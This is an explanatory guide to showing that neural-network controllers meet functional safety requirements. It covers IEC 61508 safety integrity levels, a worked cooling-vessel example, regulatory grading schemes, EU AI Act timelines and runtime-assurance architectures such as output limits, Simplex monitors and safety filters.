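# How to show that a learned control system meets its safety functions

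## Safety functions and the difficulty a learned controller creates

A control system reads sensors and sends commands to a machine or a process. It may hold an aircraft at its altitude, meter fuel into a turbine or keep a chemical vessel at a steady temperature. Engineers traditionally designed every rule that turned a reading into a command, first in mechanical governors, then in analogue electronics and later in software. A learned control system uses a learned controller for some of this work. The learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that has been trained on data to map sensor readings to commands. It can handle problems for which nobody knows how to write good rules. But safety engineers have long gained much of their confidence in a system from reading its rules, and a learned controller has no such rules for them to read.

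The established way of judging whether a control system is safe enough comes from functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines this as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A valve that must sense rising pressure and open contributes to functional safety, whereas a thick vessel wall contributes to safety in general. The IEC 61508 standard gives the general rules, and sector standards apply them to process plants, machinery, nuclear power and other industries. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, points out in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that the processes in these standards do not address AI-generated solutions and that they deterred engineers from using AI in the past.

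### Hazard, risk and safety integrity

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot vessel or a moving train. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Some risk always remains, and IEC 61508 calls it tolerable if society accepts it in the given context. If equipment poses more than a tolerable risk, the designer adds safety functions, which are actions a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state in response to a specified hazard.

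The specification of a safety function has two parts. The functionality is what has to happen. In the IEC's pressure-vessel example, a certain valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. The safety integrity is the probability that the system will perform the function satisfactorily under all the stated conditions and within a stated period. Analysts tend to concentrate on integrity. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, argued that in some rail and air-traffic practice, analysts had looked hard at how reliably protections work and too little at how much risk they remove when they do work. A valve that opens every time may still be too small to relieve the pressure. People make the same mistake when they quote a learned controller's error rate without first asking whether its correct behaviour would be enough.

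IEC 61508 divides safety integrity into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and measures it on two scales. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard uses the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function does not act when needed. A function that controls the process continuously has no separate demands to count, so the standard uses its rate of dangerous failures per hour. A manual from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the boundary at one demand a year, with the hourly scale applying to functions that face more.

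| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one, and each higher level permits a tenth as many failures. The IEC gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function that fails once in 80 demands lengthens the interval to about 800 years. One in 80 is 0.0125, which puts the function in SIL 1, although the IEC's slide mistakenly labels it SIL 2.

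Designers run the same calculation backwards to find their target. For a function that acts on demand, they need the demand rate and the tolerable hazard rate, as equipment maker Omron's help page *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. They divide the tolerable hazard rate by the demand rate to get the permitted probability of failure. For a continuous function, the target is the tolerable hazard rate itself.

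Fowler points out, based on the standard's notes, that a SIL applies to a safety function and never to a component. A vendor who advertises a "SIL 2 network" can mean at most that the network is capable of supporting safety functions up to SIL 2.

### An invented example: the cooling controller

A hypothetical vessel runs at 370 °C and suffers damage at 400 °C. A neural network reads the vessel's sensors and adjusts a coolant valve every 100 milliseconds. The vessel heats by at most 5 °C per second, and heating stops once the valve is fully open. The owner will tolerate damage at most once in 1,000 years. A separate conventional trip, a simple device with fixed rules, can also open the valve.

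The hazard is overheating, so the safety function is to open the valve fully before the temperature reaches 400 °C. At the worst heating rate, the temperature rises from 370 °C to 400 °C in 6 seconds, or 60 cycles of the network. Measurement, computation and the travel of the valve must all fit into that time, and the temperature can rise by up to 0.5 °C during each wasted cycle.

Once in 1,000 years is about once in 8.8 million hours, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the network had to meet that figure alone, it would be performing a continuous safety function near the demanding end of SIL 2. The trip can provide part of the risk reduction, because it acts when the temperature climbs too far under the network's control. However, the network and the trip share a valve, so both fail if it jams shut.

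Whether the network itself counts as safety equipment depends on what its developer claims for it. Under IEC 61508, as Fowler explains, an ordinary control system becomes safety-related, and must meet all the requirements of the matching SIL, once someone claims that one of its functions fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times per hour (about once in eleven years). If the developer claims less reliability for the network, the trip must provide more of the risk reduction.

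Even then the network's quality matters, because its mistakes place demands on the trip. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), describes a less obvious way that AI can add such demands. In its hypothetical case, an AI system analyses turbine maintenance data, and the plant reduces maintenance as a result. The turbine then has more unnecessary shutdowns, the reactor shuts down after it, and the reactor's protection has to act more often than its designers intended.

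### Wear and mistakes

Safety engineers divide failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as when a relay contact corrodes or a sensor burns out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across many identical parts is steady enough to measure, and a spare part gives good protection. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, programming, installation or maintenance. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, their triggers include a particular combination of inputs and a particular environmental condition. A design mistake is present in every copy, so an identical spare will fail on the same input.

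According to the IEC, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, and the growing importance of systematic failures in complex systems led to the idea of SILs. The overview cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents that involved control systems in chemical and petroleum plant and machinery. In 44% of them, the primary cause lay in the specification, before anything was built. Design and implementation accounted for another 15%, installation and commissioning for 6%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and changes after commissioning for 20%. The sample is small, and another set of incidents could give rather different percentages, but in nearly two-thirds of these cases the primary cause was already present when the equipment entered service.

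### How conventional software earns confidence

Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. The standards are meant to prevent these failures through a chain of reasoning from the hazard to the code. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this chain in general terms. Engineers identify the hazards and change the design to remove or reduce them. They write requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world, and then specifications, which state how the system will do it. Programmers implement the specifications.

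The checks follow the same path. Engineers first have to show that the requirements would keep the system safe in its environment, which is a matter of judgement and often the most error-prone step. They then verify three properties: intent, meaning that the specifications satisfy the requirements; correctness, meaning that the implementation satisfies the specifications; and innocuity, meaning that anything else in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. For example, a program that needs one function from a software library may include the whole library.

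Suppose a conventional program controlled the invented vessel. Its specification might include the sentence "above 385 °C, command the valve fully open in the next cycle", and a reviewer could identify the lines of code that carry it out. If the lines were wrong, a programmer could correct them and say which behaviour had changed.

The chain sits within a controlled process. Each stage of development has its own checks, meant to catch errors close to where people make them, and any later change requires an impact assessment and fresh verification before the system returns to service. The IET concedes that these measures can demonstrate the absence of errors only in fairly simple algorithms. The remaining doubt is acceptable because conventional algorithms behave predictably across a known range of inputs.

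### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For the vessel, the first layer takes in sensor readings and the last layer produces a valve position. The weights and constants determine how the network responds to any reading, and large networks have millions or billions of them.

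Training sets those numbers. A computer starts from arbitrary values, measures how badly the network performs, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times. In supervised learning the measure compares the network's output with a known right answer, such as the valve position that a skilled operator chose. In reinforcement learning the network tries out actions, often in a simulator, and training pushes up a reward score that the developer has defined. (A third family, unsupervised learning, looks for structure in data without any right answers attached.)

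Developers of safety equipment normally stop the learning at that point and put a frozen model, whose parameters no longer change, into service. The alternative is a network that keeps learning in operation. The safety consultancy Adelard examined both options for Britain's nuclear regulator in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). It judged that showing every possible change in behaviour to be safe is likely to be infeasible in most cases. The IET also finds learning in operation inconsistent with the conventional standards, which require an assessment before each change.

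### Which links training breaks

Freezing the model still leaves the chain of reasons broken below the safety requirement. Developers can derive that requirement from the hazards in the usual way, as the IET advises for any technology, and "fully open before 400 °C" applies to a network as much as to a program. Below that level, however, they have no detailed written specification. They state a broad aim and collect data, and in Adelard's analysis the training data then serves as the specification, so anything missing from the data is also missing from the specification. This is a concern because many of the Health and Safety Executive's incidents began with a faulty specification.

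Adelard adds that a developer who could state the right output for every input would probably not need AI. The argument is strongest for tasks such as recognising objects in images, where people may disagree about the right answer. A cooling controller is an easier case because a thermometer can show whether the vessel stayed below 400 °C, and only the best valve position at each moment has no written definition.

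Requirements also cannot be traced to a network's weights. No single weight corresponds to a sentence in a specification, so a reviewer cannot find the 400 °C limit by reading them. There is no detailed specification to use in the correctness task. Innocuity is also hard to show, because a reviewer cannot separate the part of the network that serves the requirement from the part that does something else.

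Repair becomes harder for the same reason. A programmer can edit conventional code to fix a fault, but a developer who finds a wrong response in a network has to change the data or the model and retrain. Retraining shifts the network's behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled well. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effect of such a change except in the simplest models, so the developer must repeat all the tests.

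A controlled development process still partly applies to a learned controller. The program that executes the network is ordinary software, and analysts can still prove that it will not crash. The IET accepts that conventional standards can also cover the learning algorithm, and developers can keep strict records of every data set and version. But a good process is meant to prevent faults and find those that remain, and the field has not yet agreed on practices that do this for learned behaviour.

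It is also difficult to decide how to count failures. A frozen network that gives a wrong command will give it again whenever the same inputs return, so the failure is systematic. Because those inputs are so hard to identify in advance, Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as if they were random. An assessor can then speak of a failure rate but still needs a way to estimate it. In September 2024 the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that integrity might have to come from the architecture around it.

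Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar view in the 2025 revision of their report, where they hold that it is currently infeasible to avoid faults inside a learned component to the standard that critical systems require. They therefore favour what they call the dependability perspective, in which simpler and better-understood components guard the network and the developer takes little or no credit for the network's own behaviour. Under the opposing trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance in the network itself through careful training, analysis and testing. Most real systems fall between the two, partly because a guard often needs machine learning of its own. A self-driving car's guard, for example, has to recognise other vehicles, whereas the invented vessel's trip needs only a temperature reading.

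### Six lines of evidence

Developers present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with a main claim, such as that the vessel will reach 400 °C at most once in 1,000 years. Developers divide this into smaller claims, perhaps that the trip opens the valve in time and that the network rarely makes the trip necessary. They keep dividing until each claim can be supported directly by evidence such as a measurement, an analysis or a test result. Much of the evidence for a conventional program comes from the links between its requirements and its code. Developers of a learned controller have to find evidence elsewhere, and how much they need depends on the risk.

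Six lines of evidence are available, and each answers a different question.

| Line of evidence | Question | Nearest IET pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | What stops a wrong command from causing harm? | Specification and architecture |
| Training | Did the data and the training goal reflect the safety requirement? | Data; machine learning |
| Explanation | Why does the controller issue the commands it does? | Algorithmic behaviour |
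| Fault tolerance | Does the system stay safe when a sensor, a chip or the valve fails? | None of its own |
| Speed | Does every command arrive before its deadline? | None of its own |
| Testing and proof | How often does the controller fail, and which failures can mathematics rule out? | Verification, validation and assurance |

The right-hand column refers to the IET's ten "pillars of assurance", which divide the same work differently. Two pillars cover training, but no pillar is devoted solely to fault tolerance or speed, and the IET's guidance leaves much of the hardware to the conventional standards. Five other pillars have no row in the table: hazard analysis and risk assessment, security, human factors, maintenance and operation, and legal and ethical considerations.

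A developer who worked only from the six lines could miss something in those five. All six depend on the 400 °C limit, which comes from hazard analysis. An intruder who falsifies the temperature reading can make a network that passed every test respond wrongly. An operator cannot serve as the final safeguard if damage occurs 6 seconds after the first sign of trouble. The IET expects the weight of each pillar to vary with the application, and accepts that other pillars may replace or join them as the technology develops. It also wants the safety case to deal with conflicts between pillars. Conflicts arise between the six lines as well. For example, a larger network may do better in tests but take too long to compute its answer.

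## How much evidence the risk calls for

A developer should decide how much evidence a learned controller needs before collecting any. Tests and proofs are expensive, and a network that suggests maintenance dates needs fewer of them than one that moves a coolant valve. A developer who waits until the test scores are in may also choose a pass mark that the network already meets. Grading schemes give a rough first estimate of the evidence needed, based on what the AI does and what could go wrong. A risk calculation then turns that estimate into a target failure rate for each protection.

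### What the grading schemes measure

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI systems by the significance of a failure and by the amount of autonomy. Dividing each scale in two gives four regions:

| | AI assists human decisions | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three | Region four |
| **Failure has little or no effect** | Region one | Region two |

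Region three includes AI that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems. An engineer can check its output before anyone acts on it, but an error the engineer misses may stay hidden in the design, so the regulators want a robust checking process. Region four includes control and protection algorithms that AI has optimised. A person might be able to check these outputs in principle, but not in a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust components have to limit the damage.

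The hypothetical cooling network belongs in region four because it sends a new command every 100 milliseconds, too often for anyone to review each one. If it only proposed valve settings for the following week, an engineer could review them, and the network would move to region three. The regulators add that their chart is only one way to think about risk and does not show how to quantify it.

Adelard grades only the AI's autonomy. At the lowest level, "information", the AI supplies facts and the operator interprets them. At the "advice" level, it suggests actions that the operator must actively accept. "Limited control" covers simple decisions of limited scope, such as moving one actuator, and "full autonomy" covers complex sequences of actions across several connected systems.

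Autonomy affects the evidence needed because it determines how many things the AI can do. The cooling network moves a single valve, so analysts can list its possible errors: too much coolant, too little, or the right amount at the wrong time. It is much harder to list the sensor readings that cause those errors. Adelard warns that the output of such components is often a badly behaved function of the input, and that a little noise on a steady signal may make the output oscillate. For a fully autonomous system, analysts probably can't list even the possible actions. Adelard therefore expects full autonomy to remain limited to uses with no safety significance, or to uses with external constraints, such as a robot in an enclosed space. It recommends first developing assurance methods for autonomy levels up to limited control.

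The cooling network does not fit the "limited control" level perfectly. It has only one actuator, but Adelard also expects an operator at this level to provide some oversight and step in if necessary, and the vessel's operator would have 6 seconds to do so. A developer who adopted the label without checking this condition would be relying on a safeguard that does not exist.

An AI system with a low level of autonomy is not necessarily low-risk. Even if it only supplies information, it can leave out a critical fact, and Adelard notes that operators may find omissions much harder to spot than plain errors. Operators may also lack the time or experience to check, particularly if the owner bought the system to employ less skilled staff.

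A third scheme comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in functional safety. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It grades the part that the AI plays in relation to the safety function, in six usage levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system and can make automated decisions |
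| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system but cannot make automated decisions, as with some diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Helps only during development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designer has separated the two |

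The developer also assigns a technology class, which depends on the methods available for showing that the AI is safe. In Class I, the existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II, they cover only part of the work, but the developer can identify additional methods for the rest. In Class III, nobody knows of adequate methods. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the software libraries that execute a neural network may be Class I, while a deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

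The two grades together determine what the developer has to do. For a Class I component, the developer follows the existing standards at every usage level. A Class II component at levels A1 to C must meet requirements that combine the usual risk reduction concepts with AI-specific measures. For a Class III component at those levels, the report gives no way to reduce the risk sufficiently. Any class is allowed at level D, the only level at which the AI may continue to learn in service.

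The cooling network's usage level depends on what its developer claims. If the network is part of the safety function, it is at level A1. If the developer leaves the safety function to the trip, level C fits well, because the Bureau of Indian Standards text's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.

The technology class is harder to settle. The introduction to TR 5469 points out that a transparent and fairly complete model is more likely where scientists understand how the key quantities are related. The physics of heating and cooling is well understood, which favours Class II. But the developer can justify Class II only by naming the additional methods and showing that they work. The class is meant to guide how much evidence to collect, yet it depends partly on what evidence the developer can get. The developer may therefore have to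 start with a provisional class and revise it.

| Scheme | What it measures | Result for the cooling network |
|---|---|---|
| Four regions | Consequence of failure, and the chance to check an output in time | Region four |
| Autonomy levels | How far the AI can plan and act by itself | Limited control, but without useful operator oversight |
| Usage levels and technology classes | Role in the safety function, and whether adequate methods exist | A1 or C, provisionally Class II |

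Each scheme leaves out something that another includes. Adelard's levels do not measure consequences, so a network that adjusts an office radiator and one that cools a reactor could both be at "limited control". The four regions do not account for whether anyone knows how to assure the technology. TR 5469 does, but its usage levels do not distinguish a small accident from a large one. A developer can reasonably use all three and investigate any surprising result, though none of them produces a failure rate.

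### Standards and law in late 2026

TR 5469 describes methods but does not require any of them. It also notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing TS 22440, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. The *Artificial intelligence* project page from DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as a companion to the existing functional safety standards, so developers will still need IEC 61508 or its equivalent in their sector.

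ISO/IEC is still developing *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which keeps the earlier report's title. Part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024, and DIN still listed it as a project in May 2026. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026. These drafts can still change, so a developer who uses one should record its version and expect to revisit the safety case.

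The European Union's AI Act places its heavier obligations on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component and postponed those obligations. It came into force on 27 July 2026.

Under the new definition, a component qualifies if it performs a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The legislators explain that AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation does not perform a safety function. A component also qualifies if its failure could endanger people or property, whatever its purpose.

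The cooling network's developer could therefore call it an optimiser and leave the safety function to the trip. But AI without a safety purpose can still meet the definition if its failure is dangerous, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *Digital Omnibus AI*. The developer would have to argue that the trip removes the danger, and the definition leaves room for an authority to disagree.

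The dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

| Case | Main date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III of the AI Act) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery: the Machinery Regulation begins to apply | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery: additional AI requirements apply | By 2 August 2028 |

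Machinery has separate dates because legislators wanted to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's main technical obligations and requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, a manufacturer should then in principle need only one conformity assessment, though the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). From January 2027, a machine with a learned safety function must meet the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements, even if the new ones are not ready. No harmonised standards under that regulation yet explain how to meet the general requirements with AI.

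Under the AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. A developer who plans to retrain a network should first find out whether the retrained network would end the exemption.

### Three claims a developer can make

A grade indicates how hard to look, and the developer must then decide what to show. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build sufficient confidence in an AI component by itself, so it expects the safety case to concentrate on the whole system. It sets out three high-level claims:

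1. The system tolerates the failure, because no output of the AI can lead to a hazard.
2. The AI could cause a hazard, but other components or people prevent it.
3. The AI could cause a hazard, but its use prevents or reduces more significant risks.

To support the claim of tolerance, the developer must know every possible output and show that each is safe. Something other than AI usually has to set the bounds, such as a cap in conventional software or a mechanical stop. The cooling network cannot meet this condition because one possible output, a closed valve, leads to overheating. The designer could fit a mechanical stop to keep the valve from closing, but at the worst heating rate only a fully open valve is known to halt the heating. The stop would therefore have to hold the valve fully open, which would leave the network nothing to adjust.

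The claim of prevention suits the vessel better, since the trip can open the valve when the network fails to. The developer then has to show that the trip detects the problem and acts in time. This may be easier than explaining the network, because the trip only compares a temperature with a limit and does not work out the best valve position.

The claim of benefit covers risks that remain after these measures. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a glove box, a sealed container in which workers handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. If AI does the handling, it might damage the container, but that risk may be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose. The regulators would still want designers to plan the recovery, since someone may have to approach the box after a failure. If recovery exposes people to more danger than the original task did,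 the argument for using AI is much weaker.

Adelard expects most systems to need a mixture of claims. For the vessel, the developer might claim tolerance for small errors that only waste coolant, prevention for a valve left closed, and benefit for any risk the trip does not remove. Benefit here means a reduction in risk, so lower coolant costs would not support that claim.

### ALARP and the design without AI

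In the United Kingdom, meeting a numerical target is not enough, because risks must also be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty holder has to keep reducing a risk until the cost and effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A measure that costs slightly more than its benefit is therefore still required. Ladkin (2008) describes ALARP as a requirement of English law and notes that the Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system meets it.

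Suppose the vessel's owner shows that damage will occur no more than once in 1,000 years, which is tolerable by the owner's own standard. ALARP still requires the owner to install a second temperature sensor if it would cut the risk further for very little money.

The same duty is why a safe set of outputs cannot by itself justify using a network. Adelard observes that if every output within some range is safe, a random number generator working in that range would be safe too. Its risk would be tolerable, but there would be no reason to install it. The developer also has to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional component, which requires at least some evidence that it does its job well.

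The developer should describe the best design without AI early on. Engineering standards favour the simplest suitable technology, and the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC conclude that AI may unnecessarily complicate an otherwise straightforward system. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that a trial of nuclear regulation in Britain found that developers should state AI's benefits clearly, particularly in comparison with traditional technologies.

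Adelard identifies three kinds of benefit from AI, which lead to different comparisons. First, AI may do something that no conventional system or feasible number of people could do. The benefit can then be large, but there is little to check the AI against and nothing to replace it when it fails. Second, AI may do an existing job better, in which case the conventional system sets the standard and may also serve as a backup. Third, AI may do a person's job no better than the person but keep them away from a hazard.

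Conventional controllers can regulate temperature, so the cooling network can be justified only by better performance. The strongest argument for it would be that it keeps the temperature steadier when conditions change quickly and so needs the trip less often. Adelard names this kind of optimisation as a good candidate for AI, provided that other measures keep the results within safe bounds, but doubts that a marginal gain on some inputs could satisfy ALARP if the AI also brought significant new hazards. If a conventional controller for the vessel would lose control just as rarely as the network, the network would offer no safety benefit, and its less predictable failures would count against it.

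After a later sandbox project, the ONR (2026) nevertheless reported that nuclear operators could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within the existing regulatory framework than industry had first proposed. Under existing law, those uses must still be compared with simpler designs.

### Dividing the risk between the network and the trip

The developer can now put numbers on the claims. The owner of the invented vessel tolerates damage at most once in 1,000 years, or 10⁻³ times a year. Damage occurs if the network loses control of the temperature and the trip then fails to act. If these failures are independent, the calculation is:

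rate of damage = rate at which the network loses control × trip's probability of failure on demand

If the developer takes no credit for the network and assumes that it loses control once a year, the trip may fail on at most one demand in 1,000, a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³. If the developer claims that the network loses control only once in ten years, the allowed probability rises to 10⁻².

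| Network loses control | Rate per hour | Trip's permitted probability of failure on demand | Trip's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | SIL 2, at its strictest limit |
| Once in 10 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | SIL 1, at its strictest limit |
| Once in 100 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹ | Just outside SIL 1 |

Every tenfold improvement in the network lowers the trip's requirement by one band, but only if the developer can prove the improvement. One loss in ten years (87,600 hours) is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, just above the 10⁻⁵ minimum that IEC 61508 lets a developer claim for an ordinary control system. If the developer claimed one loss in 12 years, the network would count as safety-related, which would change its legal and technical status. It would then have to meet the standard's full requirements, and few people would know how to show that a neural network does.

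A claimed failure rate within the permitted limit still needs support. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* summarises the standard's other conditions. The developer must adequately demonstrate the claimed rate, identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and keep the control system separate from the safety-related systems. The developer of a conventional controller may be able to cite long experience with similar equipment. For a new network, a claim of one loss in ten years would need substantial test evidence, and the list of failure modes would be open to challenge.

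The network and the trip share a valve, which is a problem for the calculation as well as for separation. One jammed valve defeats both protections, so multiplying the two figures gives far too low an answer. A valve that jammed shut once in 500 years could cause damage twice as often as the owner tolerates, however reliable the trip's electronics were. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more supposedly independent protections. The developer has to add the rate of this failure to the calculation or remove the failure by giving the trip its own valve.

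Even the assumption of one loss a year needs some evidence. If the network lost control every month, the trip's target would be set on the hourly scale, at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. At exactly one loss a year, the trip only just falls within SIL 2, and any allowance for valve failures would push it into SIL 3.

For this vessel, the developer would probably do better to take no credit for the network and put the effort into a stronger trip with its own valve. Credit for the network could lower the requirement on the trip by only about one band unless the network were made safety-related, and engineers already know how to show that a simple temperature trip works. The developer would still need enough evidence to support the assumed demand rate and to show that the network outperforms a conventional controller.

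## Logical architecture: limits, monitors and fallbacks

A developer who takes no credit for the network must base the safety claim on the components around it. For the invented vessel, the claim is that the temperature will stay below 400 °C whatever the network commands. The developer has to show which components can override the network, how quickly they act, and that they work from every condition the network could create. The override can be a fixed limit on the output, a switch to a simpler controller, or a filter that adjusts unsafe commands. Monitors on the network's inputs can warn when conditions become unfamiliar, and a person may supervise the whole system.

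### Output limits

The simplest protection is a fixed limit between the network and the actuator. For example, a few lines of conventional code could raise any command below 20% open to 20%. The developer then has to prove that every command passes through this code and that every command it lets through is safe in all conditions the vessel can reach. The first is fairly easy to prove, but the second is impossible for this vessel, because it may need a fully open valve when the code would still allow a command of 20%.

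The 20% minimum could still slow an ordinary rise in temperature, so the trip might have to act less often. But the minimum also wastes coolant whenever the vessel needs less than 20%. Adelard describes this trade-off for AI in general, saying that tight bounds make a system easier to monitor but remove some of the benefit of using AI.

Limiting the command also does not guarantee that the machine stays within the limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a modified F-16 fighter jet. The team restricted the commanded load factor, the g-force on the pilot, to between 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the command stayed within that range, but the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g. The team had modelled the actuators as a simple lag that cannot overshoot, but the real ones behaved in a more complicated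 way. A tighter limit would have left room for the error. The vessel's developer would need a similar allowance for a valve that is commanded to 20% but sticks at 15%.

### The Simplex arrangement

In the Simplex arrangement, a learned controller runs the process while a monitor checks its state. If the process comes too close to danger, the monitor switches control to a fallback that engineers have verified by conventional means. Runtime assurance is the broader term for this and related methods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex even for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. The monitor's thresholds would come from testing and its safety constraints from formal verification.

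*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) calls the two types of fallback recovery and reversionary. A recovery fallback only prevents a specific accident. For example, automatic ground collision avoidance on fighter jets rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a crash. A reversionary fallback can also carry on with the job, usually less well. The vessel's trip is a recovery fallback, since it only floods the vessel with coolant. The owner could add a conventional temperature controller as a reversionary fallback, which would keep the vessel running without the network.

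The developer has to prove that the monitor acts early enough, that the fallback can recover from every state in which a switch can happen, and that the network cannot interfere with either.

### Deriving the switching rule

The vessel's switching rule depends on how long the protection takes to act. It needs up to 2.6 seconds to open the valve fully after the temperature crosses the threshold, including measurement, computation and valve travel. At the maximum heating rate of 5 °C per second, the temperature can rise by 13 °C in that time, so:

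latest safe switching temperature = damage limit − heating rate × reaction time
= 400 − 5 × 2.6 = 387 °C

The designer sets the trip at 380 °C. In the worst case the temperature then peaks at 393 °C, 7 °C below the limit. That margin could absorb a thermometer that reads almost 7 °C too low, a reaction time of almost 4 seconds, or a heating rate of almost 7.7 °C per second, but only one of these at a time. If the thermometer reads 3 °C low, the reaction takes 3.2 seconds and the vessel heats at 5.5 °C per second, the trip starts to act at a true temperature of 383 °C and the temperature climbs another 17.6 °C, to 400.6 °C. Any one of those errors alone would have done no damage, so the developer has to justify the numbers together.

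The lower threshold gives the network less time to correct a disturbance before it loses control. At the worst heating rate, the temperature climbs from 370 °C to 380 °C in 2 seconds, but it would take 3.4 seconds to reach 387 °C.

For this vessel, a monitor that predicts the temperature cannot safely recover any of this time, because it must assume the fastest heating that could follow, which gives the same limit of 387 °C. If the vessel were heating at only 1 °C per second and the monitor assumed that rate would continue, it would let the network run until 397.4 °C. If the heating rate then jumped to its maximum, the vessel would peak at 410.4 °C.

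The designer also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it regained control as soon as the temperature fell below 380 °C, it could push the temperature straight back up, and the trip would face a new demand every few seconds. The designer can prevent this by keeping the trip engaged until someone has found the cause. The switchover may also create a hazard, which the developer has to analyse. For example, a sudden flood of coolant might crack a hot vessel.

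### Separating the monitor from the network

Developers usually clean and rescale sensor data before it enters a network. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that if the monitor uses the same processed data, the processing code needs the same level of assurance as the monitor. In the vessel, a smoothing step that suits the network might delay the temperature signal by one second, which would use up 5 °C of the margin. The trip should take its reading directly from a sensor, preferably its own, because a shared sensor is a possible source of common-cause failure.

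Fenn and colleagues also set out what aviation practice requires before a developer can use a monitor and fallback to relax the demands on a network. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. If the protective components have to meet level A:

- the network must still meet at least level C
- the monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions
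- no failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues thought separating the components could satisfy the last requirement, but were unsure whether anyone could satisfy the first two for a neural network. The requirement to detect every failure is easier to meet for the vessel, because every dangerous command shows up as a rising temperature.

### Safety filters

A switch takes all control away from the network at once, whereas a safety filter changes each command only as much as safety requires. One type of filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle to find the command closest to the network's among those that keep the system within its constraints. Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter can enforce many constraints together, while a switching design usually handles only one or a few and may intervene sooner than necessary.

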